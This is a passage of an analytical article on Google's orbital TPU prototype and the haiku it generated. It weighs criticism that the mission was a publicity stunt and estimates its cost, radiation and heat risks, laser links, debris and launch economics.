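The Russian outlets SecurityLab, Computerra, ServerNews and 5-tv did not call the demonstration a stunt in their coverage. SecurityLab wrote that the run confirmed only that individual elements of the future system work, and that Google had not yet served outside users or trained a large model in orbit. Computerra's *ИИ на спутнике Google сочинил стихотворение и отправил его на Землю* (2026) similarly concluded that the satellite can handle single AI requests, but that this doesn't mean anyone is ready to build full data centres in space. Someone could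 accept these limits on what the demonstration proved and still think the launch was worth the money. ServerNews' *Орбитальный ЦОД Google Suncatcher вышел на связь и написал хайку* (2026) is a neutral account based on TechCrunch, and Цветкова, at 5-tv, was enthusiastic.

"Expensive stunt" combines the complaints that the project cost too much, that the task was trivial, and that Google was after publicity. Any of these could be true without the others. An expensive satellite could still carry a useful experiment, for example.

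### What the mission may have cost

Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's AI chip in orbit answers its first prompt with a haiku* that Google did not disclose the mission's cost in either of its announcements about the satellite. The value of the contract that de Selding describes might not help much to estimate this cost, because that contract is for the later pair of satellites.

The launch is the easiest part to estimate. SpaceX sells places on its rideshare flights by weight, at roughly $7,000 per kilogram. The reports on the haiku don't give the satellite's mass. Starcloud-1, which is also about the size of a refrigerator, weighs 60 kilograms, but a satellite with four TPUs, heavy radiators and a kilowatt of solar panels could weigh several times as much. A range of 60 to 500 kilograms gives the following rough estimate:

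launch price ≈ mass × price per kilogram ≈ $0.4 million to $3.5 million

This leaves out most of what Google paid for, including the satellite, the cooling design, the tests on the ground and a year of operations. Salaries alone could easily exceed the launch price. Twenty engineers who cost their employers $300,000 each would add $6 million a year. A total between several million and several tens of millions of dollars is plausible. The calculations below use $10 million, a round number in that range, but the true figure could well be three times as high.

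Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $132 billion of capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, according to Rijo. That is about $20 million an hour, so a $10 million mission would equal half an hour of Alphabet's investment. The comparison helps explain why Google could afford to try the idea, but it doesn't show whether the money was well spent.

### One poem or one more prompt

Calling the haiku "very expensive" makes sense only if the poem has to bear the cost of the whole mission. At $10 million, its twelve words would have cost more than $800,000 each. But Gemma 4 went on to answer the requests for limericks and a systems report, and every answer lowered the average without saving Google any money:

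average cost per answer = (fixed cost + added cost per answer × number of answers) ÷ number of answers

The fixed cost is what Google pays however often it uses the satellite. The added cost is what one more answer costs once the satellite is in orbit. If the TPU ran for one 20-minute session on every orbit, it would get through about 5,400 sessions in a year. At the speed estimated earlier for the E4B version of Gemma 4, each session would be long enough for 12,000 haiku. The fixed cost per answer then depends almost entirely on how many answers the engineers ask for:

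| Answers in the first year | Fixed cost per answer, if the mission cost $10 million |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million |
| 100 | $100,000 |
| 5,400 (one per session) | about $1,900 |
| 65 million (haiku without a pause in every session) | about 15 cents |

The cost per poem is a bad measure of waste if Google could lower it just by asking for more haiku about space, even 65 million that nobody needs.

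The added cost of the haiku was probably a few hundred dollars at most. A kilowatt for 20 minutes would cost a few cents on the ground, and in orbit it comes from panels Google has already paid for. Commercial ground stations charge from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars a minute, so a ten-minute pass might cost between $30 and $300. The operators need regular passes anyway to receive telemetry. Someone also had to write the prompt and read the answer, which can't have taken long.

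Sessions are limited, though, and a TPU that is writing a poem isn't running another experiment. If the engineers used a whole session for the haiku, they lost one of about 5,400, worth about $1,900 on the same assumptions. The loss was probably much smaller, because Gemma 4 likely wrote the poem in a few seconds or less and the team could have used the rest of the session for other tests.

Google had to decide whether to build the satellite and, later, whether to have Gemma 4 write a haiku on it. For the first decision, it had to weigh the full cost of the satellite against everything it hoped to learn in a year of tests. By late October 2026 it had already spent most of that money, so only the added cost of the haiku mattered for the second. Dividing the full cost by one poem doesn't help to judge either decision.

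### Whether the mission was a waste

Archfeld's objection is harder to dismiss because it applies to the whole project, not just the poem. The comparison with solar farms is also fair if only electricity is counted. Large solar farms cost very roughly $1 to $1.50 per watt to build, so $10 million would pay for 7 to 10 megawatts, or up to ten small farms of one megawatt each. If 10 megawatts of panels produced a fifth of their maximum on average, they would generate 17.5 gigawatt-hours a year, 2,000 times what the satellite's panels would generate at a constant kilowatt.

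The satellite is a hopeless way to buy electricity, but Google launched it to find out whether its chips keep working in orbit, which it couldn't learn by building solar farms. Google stated this purpose before the launch, so it didn't invent it after people laughed at the poem.

Google might have learned enough from tests on the ground. According to SecurityLab, the chips in the proton-beam test withstood the radiation dose of five years in orbit without permanent damage. Google also tested hardware for the satellite in vacuum chambers. If these tests had established whether the hardware would work in orbit, the launch would have added little.

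Ground tests probably didn't settle whether the chip would work in orbit. A proton beam reproduces only part of the radiation in space and delivers years of it in a short time, and the cooling is tested separately in a vacuum chamber. In orbit, the same chip has to withstand radiation and heat together for months, after the shaking of a rocket launch. SecurityLab notes that the laboratory results still have to be confirmed by long operation in space.

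The value of that confirmation depends on what Google does next. Suppose that a test costs C and has a probability p of preventing a later loss L. Leaving aside anything else Google might learn, the test is worth paying for if

p × L > C

If Google were about to spend $1 billion on a fleet of satellites, a $10 million test would pay for itself if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing the fleet's failure. Engineers often find faults in new hardware, so this isn't a demanding condition. But if Google had no realistic prospect of building a fleet, L would be close to zero and Archfeld would have a good case. The charge of waste therefore depends heavily on whether orbital data centres could ever be profitable.

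Google seems to intend to build more. Developpez reports in *Google signe un accord avec Blue Origin* that the company has agreed to use Blue Origin's New Glenn rockets to put small data centres into sun-synchronous orbit. Each satellite would have about the capacity of one data-centre rack, a cabinet of servers. The agreement makes it harder to argue that Google launched the prototype only for show. But Google signed it with most of the prototype's planned year of tests still to come, so the results may matter more for the design of the later satellites than for the decision to build them.

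### Whether the task was too trivial

Writing a haiku is a trivial task for a data-centre chip, and Beals more or less admitted this by calling the exchange a "Hello World" milestone. Engineers begin with easy tasks because a failure then has fewer possible causes. If the first prompt had instead asked Gemma 4 to analyse a thousand photographs and no answer had come back, the fault might have been in the upload, the image software, the memory, the cooling or the model.

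The subject of a text also has little effect on how much work the chip does. The TPU performs much the same multiplications to produce a token of a haiku as a token of a mathematical proof. The haiku was easy on the hardware because it was short. A long report would have been a more demanding test, even if it was dull.

Still, the machine-learning tests during commissioning had already given the engineers evidence that a TPU could run calculations in orbit. The haiku mainly added a test of the whole route from the ground to the chip and back.

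Google could have tested that route with any short prompt, such as a request for the first twenty prime numbers, which anyone could have checked. The need for a simple test therefore explains why the answer was short, but not why it was a poem. Google most likely chose a poem because people enjoy reading one from space and would have ignored a list of prime numbers.

The task also looks modest next to Starcloud's training run and the image analysis on YAM-9. Google couldn't rely on those results alone, because neither satellite carried a TPU. But critics can reasonably expect more from one of the world's richest companies than from a startup. Their complaint will be stronger if the prototype runs nothing more demanding during the rest of its mission.

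### Whether it was publicity

Google obviously wanted people to notice the haiku. Beals ended the announcement by saying that the chips had "officially earned their space wings", which was premature, since the same post listed the heat and radiation tests as the next step. Answering a few prompts shows that a chip survived the launch and can run, but not yet that it can run reliably for a year.

The rest of the post is more careful, claiming a first only in narrow terms and mentioning a "long road ahead". Rakt's headline still calls the haiku the first response generated outside the Earth, although Starcloud's greeting came earlier. Google didn't write that headline, but a company that announces a technical result with a poem can expect more people to remember the poem than the qualifications.

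Google may also have a financial interest in making computing in orbit look practical. ServerNews notes that Alphabet owns a significant stake in SpaceX. That stake could become more valuable if investors come to believe in SpaceX's own plans for data-centre satellites. There is no evidence that this influenced the choice of a haiku. Google would have reasons to publicise Suncatcher even without the stake, such as attracting engineers and showing customers that it is keeping up with its rivals.

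None of this makes the satellite itself a stunt, if a stunt is something done for attention and little else. The word fits the announcement better, because Google took a routine check it had to make anyway and presented it in the form most likely to get into the news.

The criticism would matter less if Google had published some measurements alongside the poem. Rijo's list of details missing from the post includes performance figures, the generation of TPU, the version of Gemma 4, the satellite's power budget and the results of the early machine-learning tests. The tokens generated per second, the chip's highest temperature and the number of errors detected would have been a good start, and Google's engineers presumably have those figures.

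There are ordinary reasons to withhold such figures. Competitors would read them, and numbers from the first few sessions might be unrepresentative. The researchers may also be saving them for a paper. The team has published technical work before, as SecurityLab notes that the study behind the project appeared in the journal Joule. For now, outsiders can't tell whether the TPU ran well within its limits or barely managed to produce a short poem.

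Google has not replied to the critics in any of this coverage. The spokesperson's remark to TechCrunch was about the state of the hardware, and Beals's post came before the criticism. Publishing the results of the heat and radiation tests, including any failures, would be a better answer than a general defence of the project, because it would show what Google had bought with the money.

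## What the haiku did not test

The haiku showed that a TPU had survived the launch and could answer a short prompt. A data centre in orbit would need thousands of chips that run for years without repairs, shed their heat, exchange data across open space and cost little enough to compete with chips on the ground. Google does not appear to have published further results from the prototype by early December 2026, so most of the evidence on these points still comes from laboratories and simulations. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) presents most of that evidence.

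### Radiation

Radiation wears a chip out slowly as electric charge builds up in its insulating layers. Engineers measure the radiation dose in rads, a unit of energy absorbed per unit mass of material. A single particle can also disturb the chip instantly by knocking electrons loose along its path. If enough of that charge collects in one memory cell, it causes a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0.

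The harm depends on which bit flips. TPUs often store a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the number's rough size), and seven for the digits. Suppose one of a model's weights is 0.5. Flipping the last digit bit changes it to about 0.504, which probably wouldn't visibly change a poem. Flipping the first exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and anything the model calculates from that number is likely to be nonsense.

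Memory chips often store extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct bit flips. A flip in the circuits that do calculations can escape this check, and the program then continues with a wrong number and reports no error. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

To find out how often it happens, Google's researchers put a Trillium TPU and its host computer in a proton beam at UC Davis's Crocker Nuclear Laboratory. They left the heat sinks on so that the chip could run at full power, and aimed the beam from below because the main heat sink would have blocked it. While the beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rads a minute, the chip ran memory tests, calculation tests and a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models.

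Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, the researchers expect a TPU in the planned orbit to absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 in a five-year mission. At its strongest, the beam delivered that in 45 seconds. Dividing the doses in the test by 150 gives the equivalent time in orbit:

| Effect in the beam | Dose | Equivalent time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| First irregularities in the TPU's main memory | 2,000 rads in total | 13 years |
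| Highest dose tested on one chip, with no permanent failure | 15,000 rads in total | 100 years |
| Silent error in a calculation | one per 17 rads | 41 days |
| Memory error that the hardware detected but could not correct | one per 44 rads | 107 days |
| Crash or restart caused by the host's memory | one per 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| Crash or restart caused by the host's processor | one per 450 rads | 3 years |

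The margin against slow damage is comfortable. Silent errors are a greater concern, but they are rare for any one user. If a chip answers one question a second, an error every 41 days affects about one answer in 3.6 million. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the rate at roughly one in 3 million and consider it "likely acceptable for inference".

The haiku provides almost no evidence about the rate of silent errors. At the measured rate, the chance of a silent error in a full 20-minute session is about 1 in 3,000, and Gemma 4 probably needed only a small part of a session to write the poem. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the haiku would very probably have arrived intact.

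Training is more vulnerable than inference because its errors can last. A bit flip in a calculation during inference spoils at most one answer, since the next prompt starts from the same weights. In training, a wrong number can become part of the weights, affect every later step, and spread to other chips when they share results. A training run on 10,000 chips, each with a silent error every 41 days, would have one about every six minutes. Many would be too small to matter, and engineers can return to a saved copy of the model if they notice a large one. The researchers write that the effect on training needs further study.

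The prototype can test the chips in real space radiation, which includes particles that the beam lacked, such as cosmic rays that are nuclei of heavy elements. An iron nucleus deposits nearly 700 times as much energy along its path as a proton moving at the same speed, so it is more likely to flip a bit.

One satellite will produce few errors to count. If the prototype runs one 20-minute session on every orbit for a year, then at the rate measured in the beam test it would have about two silent errors in all, with a one-in-six chance of none. That is too few for Google to confirm the rate precisely, though it would probably notice a rate ten times higher. The engineers could probably record more errors by scheduling sessions over the South Atlantic, where the Earth's inner radiation belt comes closest to the surface. To detect silent errors, they would also have to run calculations with known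 answers on the TPU.

### Heat

The satellite has no air around it to carry heat away, so it can lose heat only as infrared radiation. The heat first has to move from the chip, which is a few centimetres across, to a much larger surface. A heat pipe does this without a pump. It is a sealed tube containing a little liquid, which absorbs heat and evaporates at the hot end. The vapour flows to the cold end, where it condenses and releases the heat, and a porous lining draws the liquid back. The Decoder, a site that covers AI news, notes that Google prefers such passive cooling because pumps can fail.

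The radiator at the cold end gives off heat according to the Stefan-Boltzmann law, by which the power radiated rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature. Its area is then:

area = heat to remove ÷ (ε × σ × T⁴ − heat absorbed per square metre)

Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and T is the radiator's temperature in kelvins. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and 0.9 is typical of a good coating. A radiator that is edge-on to the sun still absorbs some warmth from the Earth, for which 100 watts per square metre is a reasonable allowance. For one kilowatt of heat and a panel that radiates from one side, the results are:

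| Radiator temperature | Net heat given off per square metre | Area for one kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 276 W | 3.6 m² |
| 50°C | 455 W | 2.2 m² |
| 80°C | 692 W | 1.4 m² |

A radiator at 50°C must be somewhat bigger than a door to shed one kilowatt of heat. The solar panels to generate that kilowatt would be larger, about 3.7 square metres at the efficiency the researchers assume for SpaceX's Starlink satellites, so the radiator's area is no fundamental obstacle. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a cost analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, finds that cooling could even be cheaper in orbit than on Earth.

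A hotter radiator can be smaller and lighter, but the chip must be even hotter for heat to flow to the radiator, and heat shortens a chip's life. Every joint between the chip and the radiator adds to the temperature difference. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 22 hectares of radiator at 50°C, spread over many satellites that must not block one another's heat.

Google has published less evidence on cooling than on radiation. The researchers describe the heat pipes and radiators but report no cooling experiment, and they leave thermal management to later missions. Google has since tested the complete prototype in a vacuum chamber, NPR reported on launch day.

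Engineers can compare the temperatures of the chips and radiators in orbit with their predictions. They can also see whether the radiators work less well over the year as sunlight and traces of atmospheric oxygen damage their coatings. But because the TPUs run only in short sessions, they may never reach the steady temperature of a chip that works around the clock. They will heat up and cool down thousands of times, which strains soldered joints more than constant running would. A year without failures would suggest that the joints can withstand this strain, but it would not show that the cooling system could support a chip in continuous use.

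### Laser links and close formations

NPR reports that Google envisions putting dozens of TPUs on each satellite, so hundreds of satellites would have to work together to match a big training cluster on the ground.

In Google's data centres, each TPU connects to its neighbours at hundreds of gigabits per second. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, and the researchers want about 10 terabits per second, at least a hundred times as much. They propose using the kind of transceivers that data centres already use, which send many colours of light along one beam.

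Those transceivers need a stronger signal than long-distance links provide. Over 5,000 kilometres, a beam from a telescope 10 centimetres wide spreads to a spot at least 190 metres across. A receiving telescope of the same size collects at best 1.6 microwatts of the 5 watts transmitted, but the receiver for a 24-colour beam needs about 240 microwatts. The power received quadruples each time the distance halves, so satellites within about 300 kilometres of each other would receive enough power.

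Google wants the satellites much closer than that so that each link can use several beams at once. At 320 metres, the spots are small enough for 16 little telescopes, each with its own beam, to fit into the same 10-centimetre opening. If each beam used 24 colours of light to carry 9.6 terabits per second, the link would carry about 150 terabits per second.

In the laboratory, the researchers reported a total of 1.6 terabits per second, 800 gigabits in each direction, over a short path through air with stationary equipment. In orbit, both ends of the link move, and for satellites five kilometres apart, the beam has to stay within about five millimetres of its target. Commercial terminals already aim this precisely over thousands of kilometres, but Google has not yet shown that accuracy together with its much higher data rate.

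In the simulated cluster, 81 satellites stay within a kilometre of the centre, and the distance between neighbours varies between roughly 100 and 200 metres. They don't need to fire their engines constantly to stay together, because their slightly different orbits all take the same time to complete, so they return to the same arrangement after every lap. Earth's bulge at the equator gradually distorts this arrangement. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that slightly changing the cluster's shape would reduce the necessary correction to less than 3 metres per second a year for a satellite one kilometre from the centre. That takes little fuel, but the calculation is simplified, and nobody has flown so many satellites so close together.

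### Debris

Fortune (2025) raised the problem of space junk within a month of Google's announcement of Suncatcher. Objects in low orbits often meet at around 10 kilometres per second, and at that speed a one-gram fragment has as much energy as a one-tonne car at 36 kilometres an hour. A hit could disable any satellite, and in a tight cluster it would also endanger the satellites around it.

Suppose a satellite in the cluster broke up and its pieces flew off evenly in all directions. If it had eight neighbours 150 metres away, each presenting a target of ten square metres, roughly one piece in 3,500 would hit one of them. The 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 produced about 2,000 pieces large enough to track and many more that were too small, so debris from a similar break-up inside the cluster could easily hit a neighbour. A piece moving at 100 metres per second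 would arrive in a second and a half, too soon for any satellite to dodge.

Operators can avoid the larger pieces of debris because radar tracks them, but a satellite in a cluster can't move aside without interrupting its laser links and possibly getting in another satellite's way. Google's researchers propose using machine learning to control the formation and prevent collisions, but they do not estimate how often debris would strike the cluster or what would happen to the remaining satellites afterwards. The prototype flies alone, so it can't help answer either question.

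### Whether launches will become cheap enough

Google's economic case depends on launch prices falling to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Estimates of the current price vary with the rocket and the type of contract. Michigan Public (2026) gives about $1,000 per kilogram, Forethought gives about $1,500, and the Google researchers use $3,600 for a reusable Falcon 9. By these estimates, the price has to fall to between a fifth and an eighteenth of its current level. Small customers on shared flights pay more.

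The researchers get to $200 with a learning curve. They find that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. Starting from the Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,800 per kilogram and about 400 tonnes launched, the price after n doublings is:

price per kilogram = $1,800 × 0.8ⁿ

Reaching $200 takes almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes. If each flight carries 200 tonnes, that is some 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new giant rocket, or 180 a year for a decade.

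This result is sensitive to the learning rate, which ranged from 18 to 24 per cent depending on the data the researchers chose. By the same formula, about 500 Starship flights are needed at 24 per cent and about 4,300 at 18 per cent. The researchers also estimated costs from Starship's planned design, and found that SpaceX could charge less than $250 per kilogram if it used each part ten times. That estimate does not rely on the learning curve, but it does depend on SpaceX achieving the reuse it has planned.

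To compare orbit with the ground, the researchers spread the cost of launching a satellite over the power it generates during its life:

launch cost per kilowatt per year = price per kilogram × mass ÷ (power × years in service)

A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. The same calculation for other satellites shows how much the design matters:

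| Satellite or power source | At $3,600 per kilogram | At $200 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| Iridium | $124,600 | $6,900 |
| OneWeb | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Electricity for a US data centre | $570 to $3,000 | $570 to $3,000 |

At $200 per kilogram, the best satellite's launch cost falls within the range of US electricity costs but is still higher than the cost of power in the cheapest places. The launch price would have to fall to about $140 per kilogram to match those. The comparison also favours orbit because it counts the full price of electricity on Earth but leaves out the cost of building the satellite. Starlink satellites also don't carry racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them. If these doubled the mass per kilowatt, the $810 would become $1,620. Google's researchers say they have not done a full economic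 analysis.

Forethought arrived at a similar threshold. It estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as present-day off-grid power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, but would become cheaper than every current source on the ground only at about $50. It thinks the case depends almost entirely on SpaceX reusing Starship as successfully as it reuses the Falcon.

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, objected more bluntly that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reported the same remarks on 8 November, nine days after the haiku. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," Corio said. Her figure is an upper limit, but if the true ratio is close to it, cheaper launches won't close the gap.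 At 100 times the cost, a fall in launch prices from $3,600 to $200 would still leave a data centre in orbit more than five times as expensive as one on Earth, even if launches made up its entire cost.

The best argument for Corio's caution is that electricity is a minor part of the cost of AI computing. A new AI data centre costs very roughly $40,000 per kilowatt, most of it for chips and related equipment. Spread over five years, that is $8,000 per kilowatt a year, several times the price of the electricity in most places. Free sunlight can save only the cost of electricity, so the savings have to be weighed against any spending on the data centre that is wasted because the chips are less productive in orbit. If faults took up a tenth of the chips' working time, the loss would be $800 per kilowatt a year, about as much as the launch cost in Google's most favourable case.

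Faults are also harder to deal with in orbit, where no technician can replace a broken chip. Google's researchers suggest launching spare chips. Forethought estimates that operators might need about 38 per cent more solar panels, racks, cooling and other supporting hardware over five years to make up for chips they can't replace. Brandon Lucia, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told NPR that maintenance problems are 10 or perhaps 100 times as costly and complex in space, "and so there has to be a big payoff".

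The prototype will provide only a little evidence on reliability. If a tenth of TPUs failed in orbit each year, there would still be a 66 per cent chance that all four on board survived the first year.

Beals told NPR he thinks orbital computing will take more than five years to become cheaper than computing on Earth. Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive in three to five years if Starship's development stays on track, but thinks they are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. Beals's estimate seems safer, since Forethought's leaves little time for delays to Starship, which has to fly far more often than any rocket has before.

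### The two satellites planned for 2027

If the prototype's TPUs keep working, the two satellites planned for 2027 will test the laser links. Сизов writes that Google wants links fast enough for satellites to share one large computation, and that almost no other company planning data centres in space does.

The two satellites should show how much link speed matters. Suppose each trains a copy of a model with eight billion weights, and they exchange their changes after every step. At two bytes per weight, each has to send 16 gigabytes. This takes 0.16 seconds at the laboratory test's 800 gigabits per second, but 13 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, and the chips might sit idle during that time. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange data less often, which would make slower links more useful.

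Inference could run with much less bandwidth between satellites, since a model that fits on one satellite doesn't need to exchange data with others. Forethought expects limited bandwidth to restrict orbital data centres to inference at first. The radiation tests support the same expectation, so Google may find a use for single satellites well before it can fly a cluster.

For the cluster, the most useful results from 2027 would be the data rate the link sustains over days, how often the link drops out, and how much faster the two satellites finish a shared task than one alone. Keeping two satellites in position is much simpler than keeping 81, because each has only one neighbour to avoid, while a satellite in the middle of the simulated cluster has eight.
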